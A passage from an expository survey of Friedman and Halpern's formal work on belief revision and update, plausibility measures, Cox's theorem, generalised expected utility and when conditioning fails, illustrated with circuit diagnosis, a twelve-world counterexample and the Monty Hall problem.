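- X1 outputs 1 if the first two inputs differ.
- X2 outputs 1 if X1's output differs from the third input. Its output is the sum digit.
- A1 outputs 1 if the first two inputs are both 1.
- A2 outputs 1 if X1's output and the third input are both 1.
- O1 outputs 1 if A1 or A2 does. Its output is the carry digit.

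An engineer can set the inputs and read the sum and carry digits, but cannot see inside the circuit. A faulty component may output anything, including the correct value. The same components are faulty throughout.

Friedman and Halpern compare two priors. In the first, all components are equally unlikely to fail and fail independently, so runs with fewer faults are more plausible. In the second, failures are rare but some components may be far more reliable than others, so we can compare two sets of faults only when one contains the other, and the smaller set is more plausible. The first two tests in the table are theirs, and the third continues the example.

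| Inputs | Correct sum and carry | Observed | Believed faults, if fewer is more plausible | Believed faults, if only subsets are comparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | – | – | None | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | None | None |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | X1 | X1, or X2 and O1, or X2 and A2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | X1 and O1, or X1 and A1, or X2 and O1 | The same three pairs, or X2, A1 and A2 |

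After the first test, the engineer believes that the circuit works but does not know it. The test would not reveal a fault in A2, for example, because A1 outputs 1 and so the carry is 1 whatever A2 outputs.

In the second test both digits are wrong. A fault in X1 alone could explain this, because if X1 outputs 0 instead of 1, X2 outputs 1 and A2 outputs 0. If X1 is working, X2 must be faulty to produce the wrong sum, and either A2 or O1 must be faulty to produce the wrong carry. With the first prior, she believes that X1 is the only faulty component, since every other explanation needs at least two faults. With the second prior, she cannot compare one fault in X1 with two faults elsewhere, so she keeps all three explanations.

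The third test rules out X1 as the only fault. If A1 and O1 both worked, the carry would be 1 whatever X1 did, so at least one of them must be faulty, along with enough other components to explain the second test. Three different pairs of faults would explain the results. So would faults in X2, A1 and A2 together, though no two of those three would be enough. The first prior makes this explanation less plausible than the pairs because it has three faults, but the second prior does not.

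In general, with the first prior, a result that fits some of the engineer's current explanations only rules out the others. If a result fits none of them, she drops them all and adopts explanations with more faults. With the second prior, she keeps the explanations that fit the result and tries to extend those that don't, even if the result was no surprise. Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosis works in essentially the second way.

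### Revision and update

Two theories dominated research on belief change. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson (AGM) published their theory of belief revision in 1985. It came from the philosophy of science and describes how someone should change her beliefs about a world whose relevant facts stay the same, as when a physicist learns more about the laws of nature. It represents her beliefs as a set of sentences that contains all its own logical consequences. In words, its main postulates for learning φ are:

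- She believes φ afterwards.
- If φ is consistent with her old beliefs, she adds φ and whatever follows, and gives nothing up.
- Her new beliefs are consistent unless φ is itself a contradiction.
- Logically equivalent sentences have the same effect.
- If ψ is consistent with her beliefs after learning φ, then learning "φ and ψ" has the same effect as learning φ and then adding ψ.

Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon's 1991 theory of belief update, which came from work on databases, describes how to respond to news that the world has changed. Here too, an agent who updates on φ believes φ afterwards, and equivalent sentences have the same effect. If she already believed φ, her beliefs do not change. The most distinctive postulate requires her to update each possibility separately and then combine the results.

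For example, suppose an office manager believes that exactly one of two tables, 7 and 8, is in Office 1, but does not know which. She then learns that table 7 is there. If she assumes that the furniture has not moved, she revises her beliefs and concludes that table 8 is elsewhere. If she assumes that someone may have moved the furniture, she updates her beliefs and draws no conclusion about table 8, because either table 7 was already there and table 8 is elsewhere, or table 8 was there and someone has brought in table 7.

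In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, Friedman and Halpern showed that both theories amount to conditioning, but starting from different priors. For revision, statements about the world keep the same truth value throughout a run. The prior ranks all runs in a single order, with ties allowed, and gives every consistent statement some plausibility. After learning φ, an agent believes whatever is true in the most plausible runs where φ is true. For every AGM rule and every consistent set of initial beliefs, some prior of this kind produces the same revised beliefs as the rule. Conversely, the first change of belief from any such prior obeys the AGM postulates.

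For update, the world may change in any way, and each possible change has a size. When two histories start alike, the one with the smaller change at the moment they first differ is more plausible, however large its later changes are. Friedman and Halpern proved that conditioning on priors of this form gives exactly the rules that satisfy Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates.

Stating the prior explicitly exposes a weakness of update. Suppose a woman parks her car with a full tank at time 1 and goes indoors. At time 3 she finds the car where she left it, and at time 4 she notices that the tank is no longer full. She might suspect that her husband borrowed the car while she was indoors. Update instead makes her believe that the fuel vanished after time 3, because that history contains nothing unusual until then, while the borrowing would have been unusual at time 2. She cannot correct her beliefs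 about the past. Friedman and Halpern allow that some other prior might satisfy the same postulates and avoid this result, though theirs seems the most direct reading of the theory. Update is safe when each observation contains enough information about what has just changed, which is more likely in a database than in a robot's surroundings.

The difference between the theories also depends partly on language. Adding a time to "the car is outside", as in "the car is outside at time 3", gives a statement whose truth doesn't change. If we add a time to every statement, a system for update meets nearly all the conditions for revision. The main exception is that its prior may leave some runs incomparable.

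In their earlier paper, Friedman and Halpern had proved that conditioning a prior in a larger system can reproduce the successive beliefs of almost any agent who never forgets and never revives a possibility she considered completely implausible. That conditioning can represent both theories is therefore less remarkable than it may sound. The form of each prior is more informative, because it shows that update postpones unusual events.

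Both representations also assume that observing φ tells an agent only that φ is true. Friedman and Halpern consider this unreasonable in most domains. Suppose a woman is often outdoors and hardly ever in her basement, where her children often leave the light on. If all she learns is that the light is on, she should still think it more plausible that she is outdoors. But if she learns this by seeing the light, she must be in the basement. The circuit example violates a related requirement, that every consistent statement be observable, because the engineer never observes a fault directly.

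### What counts as an observation?

These hidden assumptions led Friedman and Halpern to a broader complaint about how researchers studied belief revision. Researchers usually proposed postulates, defended each in a sentence or two, and proved a theorem about them. In *Belief Revision*, Friedman and Halpern argue that nobody can judge a postulate without first saying what it means to believe something and what status new information has.

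They start with two postulates that the philosopher Hans Rott had called "beyond controversy". One is that an agent believes φ after learning it. But a scientist who thinks heavy objects fall faster might drop a heavy book and a light one from the Tower of Pisa, see them land together, and reasonably want to repeat the experiment before changing her mind.

The other is that learning something one already believes changes nothing. Suppose an agent believes both p and q, but q more firmly. If she learns that at least one of them is false, she gives up p. But if she first observes p, and so becomes surer of p than of q, she gives up q instead. Observing p left her set of beliefs the same but changed how she would revise it. Her next beliefs therefore depend on more than that set and the new sentence, but the AGM theory treats revision as a function of those two alone.

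Confusion on this point led to a dispute. In 1994 Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed that if φ contradicts ψ, then learning ψ and later φ should have the same effect as learning φ alone. Michael Freund and Lehmann replied that this rule is inconsistent with the AGM postulates. Yet Darwiche and Pearl had described a method that seemed to satisfy both the rule and the postulates.

An example shows how both sides could be right. Ann believes that an animal is a red mammal, and Ben believes that it is a grey one. Both learn that it is a red bird, and then that it is a mammal after all. If their next beliefs depend only on their current ones, they must end up agreeing, because they believed the same things after learning that it was a red bird. But on Darwiche and Pearl's proposal, that first step should make no difference, so Ann should again believe that the animal is red and Ben that it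 is grey. The contradiction disappears if each of them also has a ranking of worlds, since their rankings can differ even when their beliefs agree. Darwiche and Pearl's method revised rankings, while Freund and Lehmann's objection was about sets of beliefs.

A plausibility ranking of worlds does not by itself determine how the ranking should change when we learn that φ is true. Craig Boutilier's method changes it as little as possible, moving the most plausible worlds where φ is true to the top and leaving the rest in order. Suppose we see a strange animal that seems to be a bird, notice that it is red, and then hear from an expert that it is a mammal. When we noticed the colour, only worlds where the animal is a red bird moved to the top. Worlds where it is a red mammal remained no more plausible than worlds where it is a mammal of another colour. We therefore stop believing that the animal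 is red, though the expert said nothing about its colour.

Friedman and Halpern describe two ways to be explicit about observations. An agent can treat them as knowledge and condition on them, as the engineer does. Darwiche and Pearl's proposal then holds trivially, because the agent can never make observations that contradict each other. The agent can also weigh an observation against what she already believes, as the scientist at Pisa does, and may reject it.

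Defenders of the AGM approach have a reply to criticism of the first postulate. Gärdenfors took a belief set to contain whatever the agent accepts as true, and revision to begin only once she has accepted φ, so she then believes φ by definition. A reviewer of Friedman and Halpern's paper similarly objected that words like "learns" and "observes" already favour one picture of belief change. Friedman and Halpern agreed that the words are biased, but saw this as a further reason to make the picture explicit. They also thought that Gärdenfors's reading leaves out the difficult part, deciding when to accept something. Others modified the theory instead. Darwiche and Pearl restated their proposal for rankings in 1997, and Sven Ove Hansson and Makinson studied forms of revision in which an agent may reject new information.

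The critique is strongest against theories of repeated revision, where the example of p and q is hard to answer. It is weaker against theories of a single change of belief, since the AGM postulates match conditioning on a ranking. Friedman and Halpern also acknowledge that their own model of revision, because it treats observations as knowledge, cannot handle an agent who is told p, then ¬p, then p again, while the AGM theory can.

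### Losing a belief without gaining one

*Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Belardinelli and Zhang, 2026) questions the use of plausibility orderings. In one example, Alice believes that she locked her office door, and Bob tells her that it might be open. She stops believing that it is locked, but does not come to believe that it is open. Belardinelli and Zhang argue that the usual plausibility models, which change an ordering of worlds by combining it with an ordering of events, cannot properly represent announcements like Bob's. They propose a rule that uses no ordering. If an agent believes φ and hears that φ might be false, she adds worlds where φ is false to those that fit her beliefs. If she does not believe φ, nothing changes. This rule violates many AGM postulates.

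A prior over runs can reproduce Alice's change of belief if the runs include Bob's remark. The modeller gives rank 0 (most plausible) to runs where the door is locked and Bob says nothing, and rank 1 to all the others. At first Alice believes that the door is locked. Once Bob speaks, only runs of rank 1 remain, some with the door locked and some with it open, so she suspends judgement. But the modeller has to choose these ranks in advance for every remark that someone might make, which Belardinelli and Zhang's rule does not require.

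Belardinelli and Zhang also object that plausibility models make agents infallible about their own beliefs. They describe an employer who says he believes in gender equality but consistently favours one gender when hiring. He may believe that candidates of that gender are better qualified, while falsely believing that he holds no such belief. Friedman and Halpern's definition cannot represent him either, because it implies that agents always know what they believe.

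## 1999 to 2008: whether degrees of belief must be probabilities

Friedman and Halpern's models let an agent measure plausibility on almost any scale. In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox had argued that the choice among numerical scales hardly matters, because every reasonable numerical measure of belief can be converted into probability. Edwin Jaynes built a philosophy of statistics on this result, and in 1988 the AI researcher Peter Cheeseman called it the "strongest argument for use of standard (Bayesian) probability theory". In 1999 Halpern showed that the argument fails when there are finitely many worlds, unless one adds assumptions that are much harder to defend than the usual ones.

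### Cox's argument

Let Bel(V | U) be the number an agent gives to an event V once she has learned U. Halpern, in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, states Cox's two main conditions:

- **Negation.** Her belief in "not V" depends only on her belief in V. For some function S, Bel(not V | U) = S(Bel(V | U)).
- **Conjunction.** Her belief in "V and V′" depends only on her belief in V and her belief in V′ given V. For some function F, Bel(V and V′ | U) = F(Bel(V′ | V and U), Bel(V | U)).

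For example, to judge how likely rain and a cancelled match are together, she only has to judge how likely rain is and how likely a cancellation is if it rains. Probability meets both conditions, with S(x) = 1 − x and F(x, y) = xy.

Cox concluded that some one-to-one rescaling g turns Bel into a probability measure. For example, suppose someone always reports the square of her probability, so that she gives 0.25 to heads and 0.25 to tails. These numbers add up to only 0.5, so they are not probabilities, but their square roots, 0.5 and 0.5, are.

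The main step concerns F. Take four events, each contained in the one before, and let z be the belief in the second given the first, y the belief in the third given the second, and x the belief in the fourth given the third. There are two ways to work out the belief in the fourth given the first, and they must agree:

F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z).

A function with this property is associative. Cox showed that any associative function with continuous second derivatives becomes multiplication when its values are suitably rescaled. A similar argument about S then gives the addition rule. The smoothness assumption matters, because Dubois and Prade had found a measure that meets both conditions with F(x, y) = min(x, y), but no rescaling turns it into a probability.

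### Twelve worlds

The argument about four events proves F associative only for numbers x, y and z that are together an agent's degrees of belief about such a chain. With finitely many worlds, there are only finitely many such triples. In *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (1999), Halpern used this gap to construct a measure that meets Cox's conditions but cannot be rescaled into a probability.

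His example has twelve worlds in four groups of three. Each world has a weight, and Bel(V | U) is the share of U's weight that lies in V, which is an ordinary conditional probability. The only exception is that when U contains all of group 4, the weight of that group's first world falls from 3 to 3 − δ and the weight of its second rises from 2 to 2 + δ, where δ is a tiny positive number.

| Group | Weights of its three worlds | First world, given the first two | First two, given all three | First world, given all three |
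|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 8 (times 10⁴) | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 3 | 3, 8, 8 (times 10⁸) | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 14 (times 10¹⁸) | 3/5 | 5/19 | (3 − δ)/19 |

Suppose some rescaling g turned these beliefs into probabilities. In each row, the last number would then have to be the product of the two before it, after rescaling. So

g((3 − δ)/19) = g(3/5) × g(5/19) by group 4,
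= g(3/5) × g(5/11) × g(11/19) by group 2,
= g(3/11) × g(11/19) by group 1,
= g(3/19) by group 3.

But g is one-to-one, so it cannot give the same value to two different numbers.

The example meets stronger conditions than most versions of the theorem require. Beliefs lie between 0 and 1, S(x) = 1 − x, and the beliefs in two disjoint events add up to the belief in their union. Halpern proved that a suitable F exists that is infinitely differentiable and strictly increasing in each argument when neither is 0. Whatever the agent has learned, her beliefs form an ordinary probability measure. They violate the rules of probability only in how they change when she learns more. Once she knows that the actual world is in group 4, her beliefs in the group's first two worlds are in the ratio 3 − δ to 2 + δ. If she then learns that the actual world is not the third, the ratio changes to 3 to 2, although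 this evidence favours neither of the first two.

Halpern at first included Cox among those who had overlooked the gap. Paul Snow pointed out that Cox had explicitly assumed in 1946 that F is associative for all numbers, and Halpern acknowledged his mistake. He thought that this made the theorem less convincing, if anything. Once F is associative and smooth, it is multiplication on some scale, whether or not it has anything to do with belief. Cox also needed S to satisfy

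y S(x/y) = S(x) S(S(y)/S(x))

for all x and y, which nobody could mistake for common sense.

### Repairing the theorem

Jeff Paris gave a rigorous proof in 1994 using an extra assumption called density. It requires that for any three numbers between 0 and 1, some chain of four events has conditional beliefs as close to those numbers as we like. Since F is continuous, density makes it associative everywhere. But density requires infinitely many worlds. Terenin and Draper (2015), in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, point out that a theorem with this assumption does not apply even to a roll of two dice.

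Halpern discussed several ways around this. One could add an endless series of coin tosses to any finite set of worlds, but the agent would then need beliefs about events she never cared about, and those beliefs would have to meet all the conditions. One could instead require the same F and S in every domain, so that a belief of 1/2 means the same in poker as in medicine. Density would then have to hold only across all domains together. This blocks the counterexample, because some other domain would contain a chain with beliefs close to 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19, which never come up together among the twelve worlds. Halpern thought this was perhaps the most reasonable repair, and it fits Jaynes's view that one notion of uncertainty applies everywhere.

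Friedman conjectured that it might be enough for all of an agent's non-trivial conditional beliefs to differ from one another, a condition that would rule out a fair die because its faces are equally likely.

Halpern replied to the theorem's defenders that none of these assumptions is natural for someone interested in one finite domain, as many designers of AI systems are. Even the best repairs exclude an agent with only a few degrees of belief, such as "unlikely", "even" and "likely". Using real numbers also assumes that the agent can compare any two events. These objections seem right if Cox's theorem is supposed to show that probability follows from common sense alone, but they have less force for someone who already wants one scale of belief for every problem.

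Later authors looked for better assumptions. Terenin and Draper replaced density with the requirement that the theory still work if one repeats the same experiment. This covers the dice, but the agent again needs beliefs about events outside the original problem.

Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, does without real numbers, density and the assumption that all plausibilities are comparable. He has four requirements for the plausibility of a statement A given a premise X:

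- Replacing a statement with a logically equivalent one changes nothing.
- Defining a new symbol changes nothing.
- Adding irrelevant information to the premise changes nothing.
- If, given X, A implies B but B does not imply A, then A is strictly less plausible than B.

It follows that the plausibility of A given X is, up to a change of scale, the proportion of cases fitting X in which A is true. The other requirements are modest, but this result relies heavily on Van Horn's assumption that plausibility depends only on the formulas A and X. The resulting measure counts all cases equally, as the random-worlds method does, so it has the same difficulty in learning from samples. Van Horn notes that Carnap had rejected this measure.

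People still cite Cox's theorem without its extra conditions. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) presents the rules of probability as the only system consistent with rational reasoning. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) applies the theorem to trials, where courts compare how plausible the two sides' accounts are, and concludes that such comparisons, if coherent, can be expressed as probabilities. But a court usually compares only a few accounts, and the extra conditions are hardest to justify in small finite settings.

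Halpern did not want anyone to give up probability because of his counterexample. He thought that there were many other justifications for it.

### Counterparts of plus and times

Part of the appeal of probability is that we can calculate with it. Friedman and Halpern had asked in 1995 how much of this is possible with other plausibility measures. They call a measure decomposable if it meets the following condition whenever A and B are disjoint and A′ and B′ are disjoint:

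If Pl(A) ≤ Pl(A′) and Pl(B) ≤ Pl(B′), then Pl(A ∪ B) ≤ Pl(A′ ∪ B′).

They proved that a measure is decomposable exactly when it has a counterpart of addition, an operation ⊕ with Pl(A ∪ B) = Pl(A) ⊕ Pl(B) for disjoint A and B. The order of the two values does not matter, raising either value never lowers the result, and the lowest value ⊥ acts like 0.

Belief functions are not decomposable, because decomposability implies condition A3, which the belief function for the broken lamp violates. To see why it implies A3, suppose A and B are disjoint and both have plausibility ⊥. Since A is no more plausible than the empty set, decomposability implies that A ∪ B is no more plausible than B alone, so A ∪ B also has plausibility ⊥.

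The gap in Cox's argument has a parallel here. ⊕ must be associative for the values of any three disjoint events, since it makes no difference which two we combine first, but it need not be associative for other values. Terrence Fine claimed associativity too quickly in a 1973 theorem about comparing conditional probabilities without numbers, and Halpern's twelve-world example refutes that theorem too.

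To calculate with evidence, we also need a counterpart of multiplication, ⊗. In 2001 Halpern called a conditional plausibility measure algebraic if it meets four conditions:

- **Sum.** If U and U′ are disjoint, Pl(U ∪ U′ | V) = Pl(U | V) ⊕ Pl(U′ | V).
- **Product.** Pl(U ∩ V | V′) = Pl(U | V ∩ V′) ⊗ Pl(V | V′).
- **Distribution.** a ⊗ (b ⊕ c) = (a ⊗ b) ⊕ (a ⊗ c), and similarly for longer sums.
- **Cancellation.** If a ⊗ c ≤ b ⊗ c and c is not ⊥, then a ≤ b.

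If V is a possible piece of evidence and U is not completely implausible given V, it must be possible to condition on U and V together.

| Measure | ⊕ | ⊗ | Value of U given V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | + | × | Pr(U ∩ V) / Pr(V) |
| Ranking function | min | + | κ(U ∩ V) − κ(V) |
| Possibility, by division | max | × | Poss(U ∩ V) / Poss(V) |
| Possibility, by order alone | max | min | Poss(U ∩ V), or 1 if this equals Poss(V) |

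Here κ(U) is the rank of U, its degree of surprise. Sets of probability measures also fit, if one adds and multiplies separately for each measure in the set. Neither of the two standard ways of conditioning belief functions fits.

Halpern requires distribution and cancellation only for combinations of values that come up. If he required them for all combinations, the last row would fail. The lower of 0.3 and 0.2 is the same as the lower of 0.25 and 0.2, so one cannot cancel 0.2 in general. But with this kind of conditioning, the product rule combines two values only if the conditional one is 1 or lower than the other.

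### When independence behaves well

Two events are independent, on Halpern's definition, if learning either one leaves the plausibility of the other unchanged. For probability, it is enough to check one direction, or to check that the probability of both events is the product of their probabilities. For other measures, these tests can give different results. Suppose a power cut and a dead phone line each have possibility 0.5 and only happen together, while "neither" has possibility 1. Possibility measures use the minimum in place of the product, and the possibility of both events is 0.5, which is min(0.5, 0.5), so they pass the product test. But learning of the power cut raises the possibility of a dead line from 0.5 to 1, so the two events are not independent.

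Halpern proved that independence, as he defines it, obeys four laws whenever the measure is algebraic. Let X, Y and Y′ be sets of variables, and suppose we know the values of some other variables, Z.

- If X is independent of Y, then Y is independent of X.
- If X is independent of Y and Y′ together, it is independent of Y alone.
- If X is independent of Y and Y′ together, it remains independent of Y once we know Y′.
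- If X is independent of Y, and also of Y′ once we know Y, then it is independent of Y and Y′ together.

The definition works less well for sets of probability measures. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 0.99 or 0.01, and is tossed twice. The tosses are independent under both measures, and also under the definition. Yet if the first toss lands heads, we would strongly expect the second to land heads too. Halpern acknowledged this problem and credited it to Peter Walley.

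### A network with ranks

A Bayesian network is a graph whose nodes are variables, connected by arrows that form no cycles. A variable's parents are the nodes with arrows pointing to it. Once we know the parents' values, the variable must be independent of everything except its descendants. Each variable has a table that gives the plausibility of its values for each combination of its parents' values. With 20 yes-or-no variables and at most three parents each, the tables have at most 160 rows in total, while there are about a million worlds.

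Judea Pearl and others had developed these networks for probability. The standard way of building one relies only on the four laws of independence, so it works for every algebraic measure. Halpern also gave conditions under which the tables determine a single measure. Among other things, ⊕ and ⊗ must be associative and commutative. All four measures in the table above meet these conditions.

For example, take three variables: whether a fuse has blown, whether a lamp is dark and whether a radio is silent. Arrows lead from the fuse to the lamp and to the radio. A blown fuse has rank 2 and an intact one has rank 0. If the fuse has blown, the lamp is certain to be dark and the radio silent, so these outcomes have rank 0 and the alternatives have rank ∞ (impossible). If the fuse is intact, a dark lamp has rank 1, a silent radio has rank 2, and a working lamp and radio each have rank 0. Because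 ⊗ is addition for ranks, the rank of each world is the sum of its three entries.

| Fuse | Lamp | Radio | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Lit | Playing | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Intact | Dark | Playing | 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Intact | Lit | Silent | 0 + 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Intact | Dark | Silent | 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Blown | Dark | Silent | 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 |

The other three worlds are impossible. Suppose someone sees that the lamp is dark. The lowest rank among the worlds with a dark lamp is 1, so we subtract 1 from the rank of each of these worlds. An intact fuse then has rank 0 and a blown fuse has rank 1, so she believes that the fuse is intact and only the lamp has failed. If she then finds that the radio is silent too, only two worlds remain, with original ranks 2 and 3. After we subtract 2 from these, a blown fuse has rank 0 and an intact one has rank 1, so she now believes that the fuse has blown.

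The ranks also satisfy the independence that the graph requires. At first, a silent radio has rank 2. Once she sees the dark lamp, the radio's silence falls to rank 1, because both could have the same cause. But if she already knows that the fuse is intact, a silent radio has rank 2 whether or not the lamp is dark. Halpern proved that d-separation, the usual test for determining independence from the arrows, also works for algebraic measures that have networks of this kind.

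Ranks are easy to supply and calculate with, but they discard information that can matter. If a thousand separate faults each have rank 2, "at least one of them has happened" also has rank 2, because ⊕ takes the lowest rank. With probabilities, that statement can be likely even when each fault is unlikely.

### Generalised expected utility

An agent who has to act also needs to combine plausibilities with the value of outcomes. In standard decision theory, an act determines an outcome for each state of the world. Its expected utility is the sum, over the possible outcomes, of the outcome's probability times its utility. Chu and Halpern, in *Great Expectations. Part I*, replace probability with any plausibility measure, and let utilities be words such as "good" and "terrible" as well as numbers. They define

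generalised expected utility = ⊕ of (Pl(outcome) ⊗ utility of outcome), taken over all the act's outcomes.

Here ⊗ combines a plausibility with a utility, and ⊕ combines the results. Chu and Halpern require that ⊕ be associative and commutative, and that an outcome that is certain contribute its own utility. They also require a relation "at least as good as" on the final values, which must agree with the one for utilities but need not be transitive or apply to every pair.

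Their theorem is that every preference relation on acts fits this formula. The proof makes each outcome its own utility and each event its own plausibility. Combining an event with an outcome by ⊗ gives a list that pairs each state in the event with that outcome, and ⊕ merges two lists. Suppose Alice takes an umbrella, which keeps her dry if it rains and burdens her if it is sunny. The generalised expected utility of this act is

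{(rain, dry), (sun, burdened)},

which is just a description of the act. We can now define one value to be at least as good as another whenever Alice likes the corresponding act at least as much. This works even if her preferences go round in a circle.

The theorem therefore does not show that everyone is rational or that people carry out this calculation. It does not recommend or predict choices. Chu and Halpern also proved that the same plausibility measure can be used for all possible preferences, with every difference explained by utilities. So without further assumptions, nobody can infer from Alice's choices what she finds plausible. The theorem covers only preferences between options that the model distinguishes. If the model describes outcomes only as "wet" and "dry", it cannot represent a preference for a red umbrella over a blue one that works equally well.

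Chu and Halpern call the lack of guidance "a feature, not a bug", because they wanted a common framework for comparing decision rules. A decision rule takes any tastes and beliefs as input and returns preferences, so a representation of the rule has to give the right result for every input, not just for one person's preferences. For example, we can represent maximin, which ranks acts by their worst outcome, by giving all non-empty events the same plausibility and letting ⊕ be the minimum. In *Great Expectations. Part II*, Chu and Halpern prove that many rules have representations that keep the same tastes and beliefs. Almost all the others, including Choquet expected utility, a rule suited to belief functions, have representations if only the order of the tastes and beliefs has to be preserved.

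### The case from betting

Instead of relying on Cox, Bayesians can use an argument by Bruno de Finetti, which Terenin and Draper summarise. An agent names a price for a promise to pay 1 if a statement is true, and an opponent then decides whether she must buy or sell at that price. If she prices "rain" at 0.5 and "no rain" at 0.6, the opponent makes her buy both, so she pays 1.1 and gets back 1 whether or not it rains. If her prices add up to 0.9, the opponent buys both from her, and she loses 0.1. She can avoid a certain loss only if her prices obey the laws of probability.

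This argument also rules out Halpern's twelve-world example. Suppose the agent knows that the world is in group 4. At her prices, a bet that pays 1 in the first world costs (3 − δ)/19, and one that pays 3/5 in the third world costs 3/5 × 14/19. Together they cost 3/5 − δ/19. She would also pay 3/5 for a bet that pays 1 in the first world and is refunded if the third world is actual. This bet pays the same as the other two together. An opponent can therefore buy those two from her, sell her this one, and gain δ/19 whichever world is actual.

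So the betting argument supports probability even in finite domains, where Cox's argument is weakest. But it assumes the agent has a single price at which she will both buy and sell a bet. Someone who would pay at most 0.4 for a bet on rain, and sell it for no less than 0.6, can avoid a guaranteed loss without having a single probability for rain. Dubois and Prade's reply that degrees of belief need not be betting rates also applies to this argument.

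### Savage's axioms

Leonard Savage argued in 1954 from preferences among acts in general. In words, his first six postulates are:

- **P1.** The agent can compare any two acts, and her preferences are transitive.
- **P2.** Her preference between two acts depends only on the states where they differ.
- **P3.** She ranks outcomes in the same way whichever event occurs, except for events she disregards altogether.
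- **P4.** Which of two events she would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.
- **P5.** She prefers some outcome to some other.
- **P6.** If she prefers one act to another, she can divide the states so finely that changing either act's outcome to any given one, in any single part, would not affect her preference.

If she has preferences among all acts with finitely many outcomes and satisfies these postulates, she chooses as if she were maximising expected utility. Her preferences determine a unique probability measure, and they fix her utilities except for the zero point and unit. This is a strong argument for probability if one accepts the postulates as requirements of rationality. It does not show that probability is the only way to describe her preferences, because Chu and Halpern's construction represents them without it.

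The postulates are also strong assumptions. P1 does not allow incomparable acts. Savage required preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including many that nobody could bring about. P6 and the other postulates together require infinitely many states, so someone who objects to density in Cox's theorem has a similar reason to object here. Savage's usual remedy was also similar. He supposed that one can add a long series of coin tosses to the problem.

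Chu and Halpern matched each postulate with a condition on generalised expected utility, so a designer can keep some and drop others. For P2, the condition is roughly that adding the same value to both sides with ⊕ never changes which side is better. Maximin violates this condition. Suppose one act gives 5 in rain, another gives 3, and both give 10 in sunshine. Under maximin, the first act is better. If both give 0 in sunshine instead, the acts tie, although they still differ only in rain. A designer who wants a software agent to guard against the worst case by using maximin therefore has to give up P2.

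## 2003 to 2017: when conditioning gives the wrong answer

In most of the models described so far, an agent learns by conditioning, whether it measures plausibility with probabilities, ranks or something else. Conditioning can give the wrong answer if the agent's model leaves out how the agent came to learn something. Halpern's textbook, *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2003), has a chapter on updating beliefs. The second edition (2017) added several of the topics below, including the Sleeping Beauty problem, games with forgetful players and weighted sets of probabilities.

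### The Monty Hall problem

A game show contestant has to choose one of three doors. There is a car behind one and a goat behind each of the others, and the car is equally likely to be behind any door. She picks door 1. The host, Monty Hall, knows where the car is. He opens door 3, which has a goat behind it, and asks if she would like to switch to door 2.

The simplest model has three worlds, one for each position of the car. She discards the world where the car is behind door 3. The other two remain equally likely, so each has probability 1/2 and she has no reason to switch. Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities* (2003), call this model the naive space. Their sophisticated space consists of runs, which also describe what Monty does. Suppose he always opens a door she did not pick that hides a goat, and tosses a fair coin to choose if there are two such doors.

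| Car is behind | Monty opens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | Door 2 | 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 |
| Door 1 | Door 3 | 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 |
| Door 2 | Door 3 | 1/3 |
| Door 3 | Door 2 | 1/3 |

Monty opens door 3 in two of these runs, which have a total probability of 1/2. Given that he does, the probability that the car is behind door 2 is (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3, so she should switch. Besides learning that the car is not behind door 3, she has learned that Monty opened that door, which he was certain to do if the car was behind door 2 but would do with probability only 1/2 if it was behind door 1.

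The answer depends on how Monty behaves. If he opens door 3 with probability q when the car is behind door 1, then after he opens door 3, the probability that the car is behind door 1 is q/(1 + q). This is never more than 1/2, so switching never lowers the chance of winning. But suppose Monty doesn't know where the car is, tosses a coin to choose between doors 2 and 3, and happens to reveal a goat. Then the naive answer of 1/2 is correct.

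### Coarsening at random

Suppose an agent learns that the actual world is in a set U. Naive conditioning on U is right exactly when the following condition holds:

Pr(the agent observes U | w) is the same for every world w in U that has positive probability.

Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random (CAR). The idea is that something replaces the exact world with a coarser description, U, without favouring any of the worlds that fit it. To see why this is the right condition, take Bayes' rule:

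Pr(w | the agent observes U) = Pr(the agent observes U | w) × Pr(w) / Pr(the agent observes U).

If the first factor is the same throughout U, the worlds in U keep their relative probabilities, as naive conditioning assumes. That factor is 1/2 for both door 1 and door 2 with the ignorant host, but 1/2 for door 1 and 1 for door 2 with Monty.

Monty could not satisfy CAR by changing his strategy. He has to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2, so CAR would require him always to open door 3 if the car is behind door 1. By the same argument, he would always have to open door 2 if the car is behind door 1, and he cannot do both. Grünwald and Halpern show more generally that if there are just two possible observations, and both can occur, CAR can hold only if the probability that both are true is 0 or 1. Only observations that never overlap guarantee CAR for every probability distribution.

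With more observations, we can test whether CAR is possible by solving equations. Under CAR, the agent observes U_j with the same probability γ_j in every world where U_j is true. The agent makes exactly one observation in each world, so the γs of the observations that are true there must add up to 1. This gives one equation for each kind of world. If there are three possible observations and exactly two are true in every world, then γ₁ + γ₂ = γ₁ + γ₃ = γ₂ + γ₃ = 1, so each γ is 1/2. If we add a world where all three are true, CAR also requires γ₁ + γ₂ + γ₃ = 1, which is impossible because the three γs add up to 3/2. With n observations there can be up to 2ⁿ − 1 kinds of world but only n unknowns, so there is often no solution.

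CAR holds if someone picks a sensor at random, without regard to the actual world, and each sensor's possible readings do not overlap. The ignorant host who tosses a coin to choose which door to look behind meets both conditions. Grünwald and Halpern proved that a slightly more general procedure produces all the distributions that satisfy CAR, and no others. In that procedure, the experimenter may also discard some readings and pick again, provided that the chance of a discard is the same in every world.

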